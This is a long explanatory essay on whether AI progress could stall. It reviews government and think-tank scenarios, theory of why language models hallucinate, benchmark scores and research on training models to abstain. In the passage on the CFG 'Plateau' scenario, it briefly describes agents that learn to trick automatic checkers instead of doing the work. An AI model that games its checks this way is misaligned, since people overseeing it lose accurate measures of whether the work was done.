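# Whether AI progress could stall on factual accuracy, multi-step tasks and data, and what a stall would do to investment

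## The forecast that AI will disappoint

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read and write ordinary language have improved fast since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and investors have bet very large sums that they will keep improving. Some forecasters instead predict that even the best systems will keep getting facts wrong and losing track during long tasks, that good training data will run short, and that progress will falter. Disappointed investors would then move their money to other technologies.

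The forecast concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A model handles text as tokens, each about three quarters of an English word on average. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict a very large body of text as the training program adjusts its parameters, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and acts. An increasingly important part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can verify the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

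Data matters because developers have so far improved their models by training them on more of it, with more computing power. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that since 2010 the data used to train frontier models has grown by a factor of 2.6 a year, and the computing power by a factor of more than four. Formulas fitted to past results, known as scaling laws, link such increases to lower prediction error. There is no guarantee that these laws will continue to hold, or that better prediction will keep making models more useful.

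A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as true. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The best-known measurements come from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which in AI means mostly data centres and the chips inside them.

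### "AI Disappoints"

The fullest statement of the forecast is "AI Disappoints", one of five scenarios for 2030 in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers, wrote the scenarios in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit, after consulting more than 70 experts. The document is dated January 2024 but came out only in April 2025.

In this scenario for 2030, AI has improved since the early 2020s, but less than people had hoped. Systems write better text but still make mistakes where accuracy matters. They struggle with work that takes many steps, such as complex reasoning or high-quality video, and usually need close supervision. AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) work semi-independently in organisations that have overcome the practical barriers. Some of the disappointment has little to do with the models,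 because many businesses still have data in the wrong form for AI and lack the skills to fix it.

In GO-Science's scenario, the large developers still lead, but problems with accuracy and quality take longer to solve than anyone expected, and a shortage of good data adds to the delay. Open-source developers catch up. Investors in deep technology lose patience and turn to fusion energy and quantum computing, where breakthroughs are starting to appear. These breakthroughs need only be big enough to attract investors with limited money, and GO-Science did not imagine them as world-changing.

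Cause and effect are less clear than the scenario makes them sound. Investors leave because AI is unreliable, but many AI researchers in the scenario despair at this U-turn because they think the faults could be fixed "if only the investment was there". If they are right, AI stays unreliable partly because the money left. GO-Science posed as an open question whether slower development might cut investment, and whether that cut might then slow development further.

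In the scenario, an "AI bust" sets off a brief financial crisis in 2025, after accuracy problems delay several prominent systems and investors quickly pull out. Many start-ups fail, and the big technology firms take more of the market.

No such bust came. GO-Science's June 2026 update, *AI Scenarios 2030*, put the growth in outside funding for AI companies at 40% in 2024 and over 200% in 2025. The missed date is evidence against the forecast's timing, but it does not refute the mechanism, since investors could still lose patience later, in 2028 for example.

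### How the forecasts have moved

GO-Science sorted the five new scenarios in its update by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off, and none has progress stopping. The mildest, "Slow Burn", replaced "AI Disappoints". GO-Science said it made the change because AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint". Even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive, it reasoned, developers could still find new ways to build existing systems into products.

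"Slow Burn" has progress slowing only after 2028, because of scarce computing power, the limits of current model designs, and a lack of good datasets for many specialised kinds of work. This data problem is narrower than the general data shortage of 2023. By 2030 in the scenario, AI systems write nearly all code, outperform experts in fields where a computer can check the result, and do well-defined jobs about as well as a competent human assistant. They remain weak at original insight and open-ended work, and people still have to step in occasionally, though less than in 2026. Both "AI Disappoints" and "Slow Burn" score 1 out of 5 for capability, but the scale has changed, and a 1 in the new edition means systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026.

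The financial part of the forecast has also changed. A market correction arrives in 2028, credit tightens and many start-ups collapse, but the largest technology companies survive. British growth slows for a while, without a recession. By 2030 the market has mostly recovered, developers concentrate on building physical infrastructure and selling what they already have, and investment does not shift to fusion or quantum computing.

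In another slow scenario from GO-Science, "Open Frontier", AI reaches the same level of capability, but progress is slow because geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and leaves developers short of computing power. The market also corrects in 2028, but because businesses find that cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are good enough for most purposes. Valuations of the leading developers fall because of competition rather than disappointment in AI itself.

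The OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues, published in February 2026 and based on evidence up to October 2025, kept open the possibility that progress would flatten. It set out four paths to 2030 and gave each a rough time horizon, meaning the length of software task that AI could complete with 50% success. The estimates started from the trend at the time, with the horizon doubling about every seven months.

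| Path | What happens to the trend | Software tasks by mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Levels off at twice the 2025 task length | 4 hours | Passenger aircraft speeds, flat after about 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Doubling time stays the same | 24 days | Moore's law in computer chips |
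| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | More than a month | The falling cost of DNA sequencing |

The days in the table appear to be full 24-hour days, since the paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes. Two days would then be about six working days.

Hobbs and colleagues argued that AI progress could stall because the gains from larger models may already be weakening, training models to reason may not carry over from mathematics and code to messier work, and the next big idea may not turn up. They also noted that researchers have found algorithmic improvements steadily for more than a decade, and that even disappointing returns from scale would probably bring some improvement. When asked about 2030, the nine experts they interviewed expected something between slowing and continuing progress, although some thought a stall plausible and all thought the range of possible outcomes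 was wide.

GO-Science, citing METR, gave a time horizon of about 12 hours for February 2026, the month the paper appeared. That is three times the level at which progress was forecast to stall until 2030. The comparison is loose, because a time horizon depends on the set of test tasks. Progress could still stall later, but it would do so at a much higher level than the one in the paper.

The scenario that relies most on data is "Plateau", one of five in *The future of AI* by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. It begins in mid-2025, and developers soon hit a "data wall". Once models have been trained on the good text on the internet, extra computing power improves them less and less, and data that AI systems generate for one another proves costly and ineffective. CFG attributes failure on long tasks to the way developers train agents, which is by trial and error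 against automatic checkers. Each field of work needs its own checker, and the agents learn to trick the checkers instead of doing the work. A trade war and a looming recession make it even harder to raise money. In the scenario, progress has levelled off by late 2026, which did not happen.

CFG then split the story into two endings. In 2027 the leading company bets on one last enormous training run, with five times the computing power of any earlier public model. Until the run finishes, the two scenarios look the same to an investor. In one, the result is only modestly better. AI shares plunge, and funding and interest fall sharply in an AI winter, although tens of millions of people keep using the products and investors gradually return during 2028. In the other, the run succeeds, and enthusiasm returns along with a wave of cybercrime.

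These scenarios are not predictions. GO-Science says so in both editions, and the OECD paper assigns no probabilities and does not represent the OECD's official view. To choose the original five scenarios, GO-Science officials took five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gives 32 combinations, discarded the inconsistent ones, and asked experts to vote on the remaining 13. The experts chose the set they found most varied and informative, and likelihood was not a criterion. GO-Science also left out any largely favourable future because it wanted hard cases for ministries to test their policies against. The inclusion of "AI Disappoints" is therefore not evidence that AI will disappoint, but the scenario is useful here because it describes what would have to happen first.

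### The claim as a chain

Capability, meaning that a model can do a task, is easily confused with reliability, meaning that it does the task every time. According to Hobbs and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5, a frontier model from August 2025, could finish software tasks of more than two hours at a 50% success rate, but only 26-minute tasks at 80%. The longer figure is relevant to someone who can check the work and try again, while a bank or a hospital will look at the shorter one and may want a success rate far above 80%. Both figures had been doubling about every seven months, so low reliability at one point in time does not show that progress has stopped.

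A stall, in which capability stays roughly flat for years, also differs from a slowdown, in which capability keeps improving but at a clearly lower rate. "Slow Burn" describes a slowdown, with the systems of 2030 well ahead of those of 2026. The difference may matter less to investors if they paid prices that only fast growth could justify.

With those distinctions in hand, the forecast comes apart into six links:

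1. Frontier models go on stating falsehoods often enough that people cannot depend on them where accuracy matters.
2. They go on failing at long tasks, so that a person has to supervise most of the work.
3. Developers run short of good training data, and the substitutes do not fill the gap.
4. Progress slows or stalls.
5. Investors respond by cutting their funding, and companies cut capital expenditure.
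6. The money moves to rival technologies such as fusion and quantum computing.

The full forecast requires all six claims to hold. As an illustration, if each had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, all six would hold about 26% of the time. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the real ones could be higher or lower, but a forecast that depends on six claims is less likely to be right than it seems when each claim is considered separately.

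Each link can also hold or fail independently of the others. Models could keep making factual errors while their time horizons lengthen, so that the first link holds and the fourth does not. Developers could run out of text and find something else to train on. The fifth link can have causes other than the earlier links, since cheap competition lowers valuations in "Open Frontier" and a trade war contributes to the loss of funding in "Plateau". "Slow Burn" has slower progress and a market correction but no exodus to other technologies. Hobbs and colleagues allowed for the possibility that technical limits halt progress while investment stays high and the public remains content with the AI it has.

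## Why language models state falsehoods

Whether the first step in the forecast holds depends on why language models state falsehoods. If falsehoods are inherent to language models, more money and computing power may not remove them, but if they result from how developers train and test the models, developers can change those methods.

In an influential paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued that pretraining makes certain errors likely even when the training text contains none, and that the usual tests then reward models for guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026 and added an experiment on four frontier models.

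### Errors from pretraining

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. It assigns a probability to every passage it might write, and pretraining moves those probabilities towards the frequencies in the training text. The statements in that text are not labelled as true or false.

Kalai and colleagues compared writing with an easier task, the Is-It-Valid problem, in which a classifier labels plausible responses as valid or as errors. Half of the examples come from the training text, which they assume has no errors. The other half are picked at random from all plausible errors. For a question about someone's birthday, the valid responses are the right date and "I don't know", and the errors are the other 364 dates.

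Any language model can serve as such a classifier, because it already has a probability for each response. Let |E| be the number of possible errors. If the model gives a response a probability above 1/|E|, the verdict is "valid", and otherwise it is "error". Kalai and colleagues proved that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a response the model writes is an error. The misclassification rate is the share of Is-It-Valid examples that the model judges wrongly. |V| is the number of valid responses and |E| the number of errors, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. For a birthday it is 2/364, or about half a percentage point. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between how often the model writes responses that it rates above the threshold and how often those responses occur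 in the training text.

The factor of two comes from the classifier's two kinds of mistake, one of which is accepting an error. The classifier accepts only responses whose probability under the model is above 1/|E|. The test presents each error with probability 1/(2|E|), so the model writes the accepted errors at least twice as often as the test presents them.

The other mistake is to reject a valid response. Suppose 30% of the training text falls below the threshold. Only half of the test comes from training text, so these rejections make up 15% of the test. About 30% of a calibrated model's own output must also fall below the threshold. Valid responses can make up little of that 30%, because they are few and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of it must therefore be errors, so the error rate is again about twice the 15%.

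Where text follows a pattern, the classifier can be accurate and the lower bound on the model's error rate is low, which is why base models rarely misspell words. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so if the date never appeared in the training text, the model cannot tell it from the 364 wrong ones, and the classifier is wrong at least half the time. The bound is twice the classifier's error rate, so a calibrated base model that names a date for such a person will almost always name a wrong one.

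A method from Alan Turing can estimate how often a model will be asked about facts missing from its training text. It uses the share of a sample that occurs exactly once as an estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. If a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 are the only ones of their species in the catch, the next butterfly has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of further birthday questions will be about birthdays the model never saw. A base model should then get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The birthdays that appear once are used only to estimate the share that never appear, and the model may well have memorised them. Country capitals appear many times, so the estimate for them is close to zero, and models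 rarely get them wrong.

The 20% figure is approximate because the full bound subtracts 2/|E|, δ, and a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The full bound holds with at least 99% probability. With perfect calibration, 20% becomes about 19% for a billion examples and less than 8% for a million. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues also described a calibrated algorithm that memorises every answer it has seen and, for other questions, picks at random among the possible answers. Its error rate is close to the bound, so no proof could raise the bound by much.

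The birthday result assumes that each question has one right answer, which can be written only one way and is unrelated to the answers to other questions. It also assumes that users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains. Errors in the training text, or several ways to write each fact, would probably raise the error rate.

The argument depends most on the assumption that the model is calibrated. Kalai and colleagues expect this of base models because δ, the measure of miscalibration, equals the rate at which the pretraining loss changes when all the above-threshold probabilities are scaled up or down together. If δ is above zero, rescaling those probabilities would lower the loss, so training should bring δ close to zero.

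A model that always replies "I don't know" states no falsehoods, which the bound allows because δ is large for such a model. If the training text answers 70% of birthday questions and the model answers none, δ is 0.7 and the bound falls to zero or below. But pretraining would not produce this model, because it imitates the training text badly. Adding more admissions of ignorance to the text would not help much either, because a base model learns how often people write "I don't know", and that depends little on what the model itself does not know.

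Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training very simple models on facts about films. These models choose each item based on the one before it. When Miao and Kearns raised the share of facts that appeared only once from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. This smaller rise is consistent with the bound because miscalibration rose too.

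They also trained four small language models on 10,000 invented biographies and deliberately made them miscalibrated by repeating some of the examples. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40% without hurting the model's recall of facts on request. But late repetition made two versions of GPT-2 worse, and early repetition reduced their false statements by only 8% to 10%. The results support the idea that both rare facts and calibration matter, but these models are years behind the frontier, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in frontier models.

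Models also make errors about facts that are not rare. They have often invented references to books and articles, although most publications appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a catalogue. In their preprint, they also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The model reads the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. Better models can remove that kind of mistake, but reasoning cannot supply a fact the model has not learned, such as a stranger's birthday.

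### Why tests reward guessing

Developers use post-training partly to remove false statements, but it removes only some of them. Kalai and colleagues argue that the rest persist because of how developers grade their models. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability c of being right, guessing earns c points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing raises the expected score whenever c is above zero. OpenAI's blog post on the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of a blind guess at a birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point.

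Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing factual errors might earn 5 or 6. Developers choose training data and methods partly by these scores, so they will tend to favour models that guess.

Two OpenAI models illustrate the problem on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Ranked by accuracy alone, o4-mini comes first, even though it made more than three times as many errors.

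The proposed remedy is to charge for wrong answers. The examiner picks a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. The expected score for answering is then

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.7 − 0.3 × 3, also 0.2. A target of 0.5 means a cost of 1, and a target of 0.9 a cost of 9. At zero the rule turns back into ordinary grading.

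Examiners have long used penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an "open-rubric" evaluation, and doing so in the main benchmarks instead of in separate tests for hallucination. The same model can then guess in a quiz and hold back where mistakes do more harm. If the rule isn't stated, the model has to be either cautious or bold everywhere, without knowing which the penalty favors. When the instructions told both OpenAI models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had trailed earlier because it declined so many questions.

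In February 2026 they tried the idea on four frontier models, using a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do not, it answers "I don't know".

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Same, with safeguard | Score, stated penalty of 1 | Same, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
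| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced wrong answers in all four models but also reduced their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But it improved every score under the stated penalty.

Even with the rule stated, the models were poor at recognising which questions they could answer correctly. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. The experiment involved no training, so it does not show how much models would improve if developers optimised them for the new scores. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

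### Errors from limited memory

The birthday argument concerns facts missing from a model's training data. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, studied facts that were in the data, and made the task as easy as they could. A model learns a list of unrelated true statements, scattered among a far larger number of plausible ones that count as false. It may reject any statement it does not recognise, so it never has to guess, but it has limited memory for the list.

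Guo and Li proved a rate-distortion theorem, which gives the least memory a compressed record needs for a given amount of error. In their theorem, a model gives each statement a confidence between 0 and 1. The minimum number of bits per fact is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) between the confidences the model gives to facts and those it gives to falsehoods. The more sharply the model separates facts from falsehoods, the more memory it needs.

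They then worked out the best use of a fixed memory under log-loss, a standard training measure that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The best strategy is to give every fact the same high confidence, give most falsehoods zero confidence, and give a fraction q of falsehoods the same confidence as facts. A model short of memory therefore accepts some falsehoods rather than forgetting facts or becoming unsure about everything. This strategy takes log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact. With 10 bits per fact, the model mistakes one falsehood in 1,024 for a fact, and each further bit per fact halves that rate.

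A library short of space might keep a brief code for each book instead of its full title. Every book it owns will match a code, but so will a few it does not own, and the librarian cannot tell them apart by code. Programmers have used a similar method, the Bloom filter, since 1970.

The model has the same confidence in the falsehoods it mistakes for facts as in the facts themselves, so answering only when its confidence is high doesn't filter them out. Abstaining can still reduce these errors in this setting, but the model must also reject some facts it could have accepted. Guo and Li's formula for yes-or-no decisions gives the tradeoff. With 10 bits per fact, a model that accepts every fact also accepts one falsehood in 1,024. If it rejects a tenth of the facts, it could lower that rate to about one in 3,200, and if it rejects half of them, to about one in 4 million. Reaching zero would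 require unlimited memory or a model that rejects everything.

Guo and Li trained tiny networks on 15,145 random strings of letters, and the networks assigned some false strings the same high confidence as the true ones. The networks needed about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum. When Guo and Li adapted Qwen3.5-2B, a small pretrained model, to recognise 10,000 identity numbers or book numbers, it needed 14% to 22% more than the minimum.

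Frontier models are far larger, but only part of their capacity stores isolated facts, because grammar and reasoning also take up capacity and reduce the training loss more. We cannot use the theorem to predict an error rate without knowing how many bits a frontier model devotes to each rare fact. The theorem gives little support to the idea of a stall, since errors shrink quickly as memory per fact grows.

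### How a model commits to an answer

Other researchers have looked inside models for the point at which a model commits to answering. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Some unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others depended on a passage that left the answer out.

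Before a model writes its first word, it assigns a score to every possible first token. Nguyen and colleagues compared the highest-scoring token that would begin an answer with the highest-scoring one that would begin a phrase such as "I don't know". The higher of the two matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases. The gap between the scores was also larger for the answerable question in about 81% of random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question. But the answering token still scored higher on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. Part of the failure is therefore that models detect that something is missing but don't act on it.

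To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable dial to each one in a model and trained the dials to separate the two kinds of question. They then pushed all the dials open, and afterwards all closed, to see which ones resisted. In the typical model, about 5% of the components mattered. Those that promote answering tended to sit in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Moderately strengthening the abstaining components reduced wrongful answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%.

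A small separate program that read the activity of all these components made the right decision 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more than the models did unaided, and cut needless abstentions to 12.7%. That is encouraging, but the study did not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, such as a birthday that the model has only partly learned.

*H-Neurons* (2025) linked hallucination to particular neurons, the smallest units of a network. Turning up these neurons' activity made models accept more false premises, agree more with users and follow more harmful instructions. The paper concluded that the neurons reflect a general tendency to comply, and traced them back to pretraining, which fits Kalai and colleagues' account of where errors begin. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), by other researchers, objected that the original study had never directly measured whether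 the same neurons are involved across tasks. The idea that hallucination has a single mechanism therefore remains a conjecture.

### Whether falsehoods are inevitable

Some researchers claim in their papers' titles that hallucination is unavoidable, as in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025). OpenAI denies this because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program never hallucinates but would be of little use as an assistant, so the useful question is how much a system can answer without error.

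The birthday bound does not settle this, because it applies only to calibrated models. Developers can break calibration in post-training, and they would have to do so to eliminate errors on rare facts. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that breaking calibration is not enough. In the framework they used, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, any model that might produce a statement from outside its training text will almost certainly produce some falsehoods, however large that text is.

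To prove this, suppose that at most K statements are true and that a far larger number, |U|, of plausible statements are missing from the training text. If every missing statement is equally likely to be true, each is true with probability at most K/|U|, so any missing statement the model generates is almost certainly false.

Das and Srivastava's theorem assumes that the true answer is just one of many equally likely possibilities. This assumption fails for a model that has learned to add, which can give the right answer to a sum it has never seen. It also fails for a model whose developers have told it which of its statements were false. Das and Srivastava suggest that such feedback could reduce hallucination while the model still says new things. Their theorem is convincing for phone numbers and birthdays, but much less so for mathematics or code.

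Another argument comes from the theory of computation. In the 1930s, Turing and others proved that no program can correctly answer every yes-or-no question in certain areas of mathematics, so a program that must always answer will sometimes be wrong. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, showed that a program allowed to abstain can avoid every error, but only by abstaining on some questions that have answers. For example, in a formal system rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, no program that always finishes can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one. This limit applies to all software, and Imamura notes that it does not predict how often real models hallucinate.

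Systems that search or check their work avoid some of these limits. A model that looks up a birthday does not need to have seen it in training, and Guo and Li point out that outside sources remove the shortage of memory. The double-answer safeguard showed that checking also helps. But searches sometimes find nothing, and guessing can then still raise the accuracy score that developers use to select models. How often this leads to false answers has to be measured, because none of the theorems gives an error rate for a frontier model that can search, check its answers and decline to reply.

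## How accurate frontier models are now

AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measures how much a model knows and how often it guesses when it does not know. Its 6,000 questions come from authoritative academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in six domains: business; law; health; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Models cannot search during the test, so they must answer from what they learned in training.

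Artificial Analysis reports three numbers. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, instead of declining or giving a partial answer. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It runs from −100 to 100, and declining to answer scores zero, as with a penalty of 1 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme.

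Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that when the test launched in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, only slightly above zero, and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%. Soon after GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave it a net score of 44, the best so far, and reported 67% accuracy for Claude Fable 5.1. Both results come from the original version of the test. Artificial Analysis had published 600 of the questions, a tenth of the test, so some developers may have trained on them, but that can explain at most ten points of the 28-point rise in accuracy.

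In October 2026, Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 published questions and those that had become too easy to distinguish between models, added new ones, and corrected faulty ones. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable. But most models score lower on the new version, so the change probably does not explain why the top scores have kept rising. As of December, Claude Fable 5.2 is first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67.

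### Knowing more and guessing less

If Fable 5.2 gets 79% right and its net score is 67, it gets about 12% wrong. The other 9% or so are refusals and partial answers. So it gives wrong answers to about 57% of the questions it doesn't get right (12 out of 21). Because the published scores are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. The questions are hard by design, and the easiest have been removed, so users would not see a 12% error rate in ordinary conversation.

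Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has a hallucination rate of only 4%, so it gets at most about 4% of all questions wrong, a third of Fable 5.2's share. But it also answers fewer questions correctly. Fable 5.2, at different settings, has the three best net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Gemini 4 Carbon therefore scores no higher than 64, and with so few wrong answers, its accuracy can be no more than about two-thirds.

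Accuracy depends on what a model has learned, while the hallucination rate depends on how it responds when it has not learned the answer. Different models have led on the two measures since the start. In November 2025, Grok 4 was the most accurate model, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at just over 25%. A low rate does not prove that a model is good, since the tiny LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8% because it declines to answer most questions.

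The hallucination rate can also make a good model look bad. If Fable 5.2 learned the correct answer to every question it now declines, it would get 88% of questions right and 12% wrong, but its hallucination rate would rise to 100%. For someone affected by a model's mistakes, the share of all questions it answers wrongly is often more useful.

Both skills vary widely among slightly older models. *Jais 3* (Jais Team, 2026), a report on a family of open Arabic-language models, compares the largest of them with three commercial models on AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA-Verified, a checked set of 1,000 short factual questions. The share of wrong answers below is calculated from the report's figures.

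| Model | Accuracy, AA-Omniscience | Wrong, share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Hallucination rate, SimpleQA-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.5% | 27.8% | 94% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.2% | 16.5% | 46% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.3% | 30.3% | 54% | 37% |
| Jais 3 (375 billion parameters) | 20.5% | 13.8% | 17% | 6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered the most questions correctly and rarely declined to answer. Jais 3 made the fewest errors but got only a fifth of the questions right. Gemini 3.8 Flash declined about half of the questions it could not answer on one test and none on the other, so a model that declines questions on one test may not do so on another. When the Jais Team reduced its models' thinking time, their hallucination rate on SimpleQA-Verified rose above 97% at every model size.

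Developers can reduce hallucination and improve accuracy at once. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by four points.

OpenAI's own figures for the same two models differ greatly from these. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reported that the company's launch post first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that afternoon, OpenAI changed them to 2% and 9.4%. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. The 2% and 51% figures could both be right, because a hallucination rate depends on how hard the questions are and what it counts. Artificial Analysis, for example, leaves all correct answers out of the denominator.

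### When the model can search

Most people who need a fact from an AI system do not need the model to supply it from memory, because the system can search. But the model still needs enough background knowledge to search for the right thing. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP", where the user clearly means the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that lacks this knowledge might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and find nothing useful.

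Models that rely on search also answer less accurately when it does not return the right passage. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and completeness on a scale of 0 to 100, was 86.1 when the search results included the right passage and 54.3 when they did not.

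Cohen and colleagues suspected that models rely too much on memory and too little on the evidence they are given. So they trained a second model of the same size on text with most names replaced by placeholders such as "PERSON184". This model could learn grammar and reasoning but few facts about particular people or places. It scored 89.4 with the right passage and 62.7 without it. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, its accuracy with keyword search over Wikipedia was 44.9%, compared with 35.7% for the ordinary model. It abstained on 19% of questions, while the ordinary model abstained on 11%.

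These models are far too small for us to estimate from them how large the effect is in frontier models. They also needed extra training on each test. Still, the result is a reason for caution about trying to fix hallucination only by adding knowledge, because a model that has memorized more has more it can draw on when it should be using the text it was given.

Developers can train a search agent to decline a question when it finds no answer, but it then answers fewer questions correctly. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained search agents by reinforcement learning, with some unanswerable questions in the training set. Without these questions, the agent declined fewer than 1% of test questions, and 47% of its answers were right. When a fifth of the training questions were unanswerable, it declined 29%, and 58% of its answers were right. However, the share of all test questions it answered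 correctly fell from 47% to about 43%.

### Training models to abstain

A developer who wants fewer false answers can train the model to say "I don't know", or add a separate program that decides which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, using Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters.

To build the separate program, which they called a selector, the researchers had the model answer 2,000 trivia questions four times each. They trained a copy of the model to predict, from the question and the answer alone, whether each answer was right. After adjusting the selector's confidence on 500 further questions, they had it show an answer only when it estimated that the answer's chance of being right exceeded a target of 65% or 85%. They compared the selector with a simpler filter, in which the original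 model judged its own answers.

The table averages results on the two targets, TriviaQA and NQ-Open. The selector learned from trivia questions in TriviaQA and was tested on new ones. It had never trained on NQ-Open, which comes from Natural Questions.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong, of those answered | NQ-Open: answered | Wrong, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model told the target | 79.4% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 74.1% |
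| Model judges its own answers | 20.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 9.5% | 43.0% |

Out of 100 trivia questions, the model on its own got about 45 right and 34 wrong. With the selector, it got 26 right and between four and five wrong. The selector removed about 30 wrong answers but also 19 correct ones, which is a good trade where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, as in a hospital, but a poor one in a pub quiz. The simpler filter let through about as many wrong answers, but only 16 right ones.

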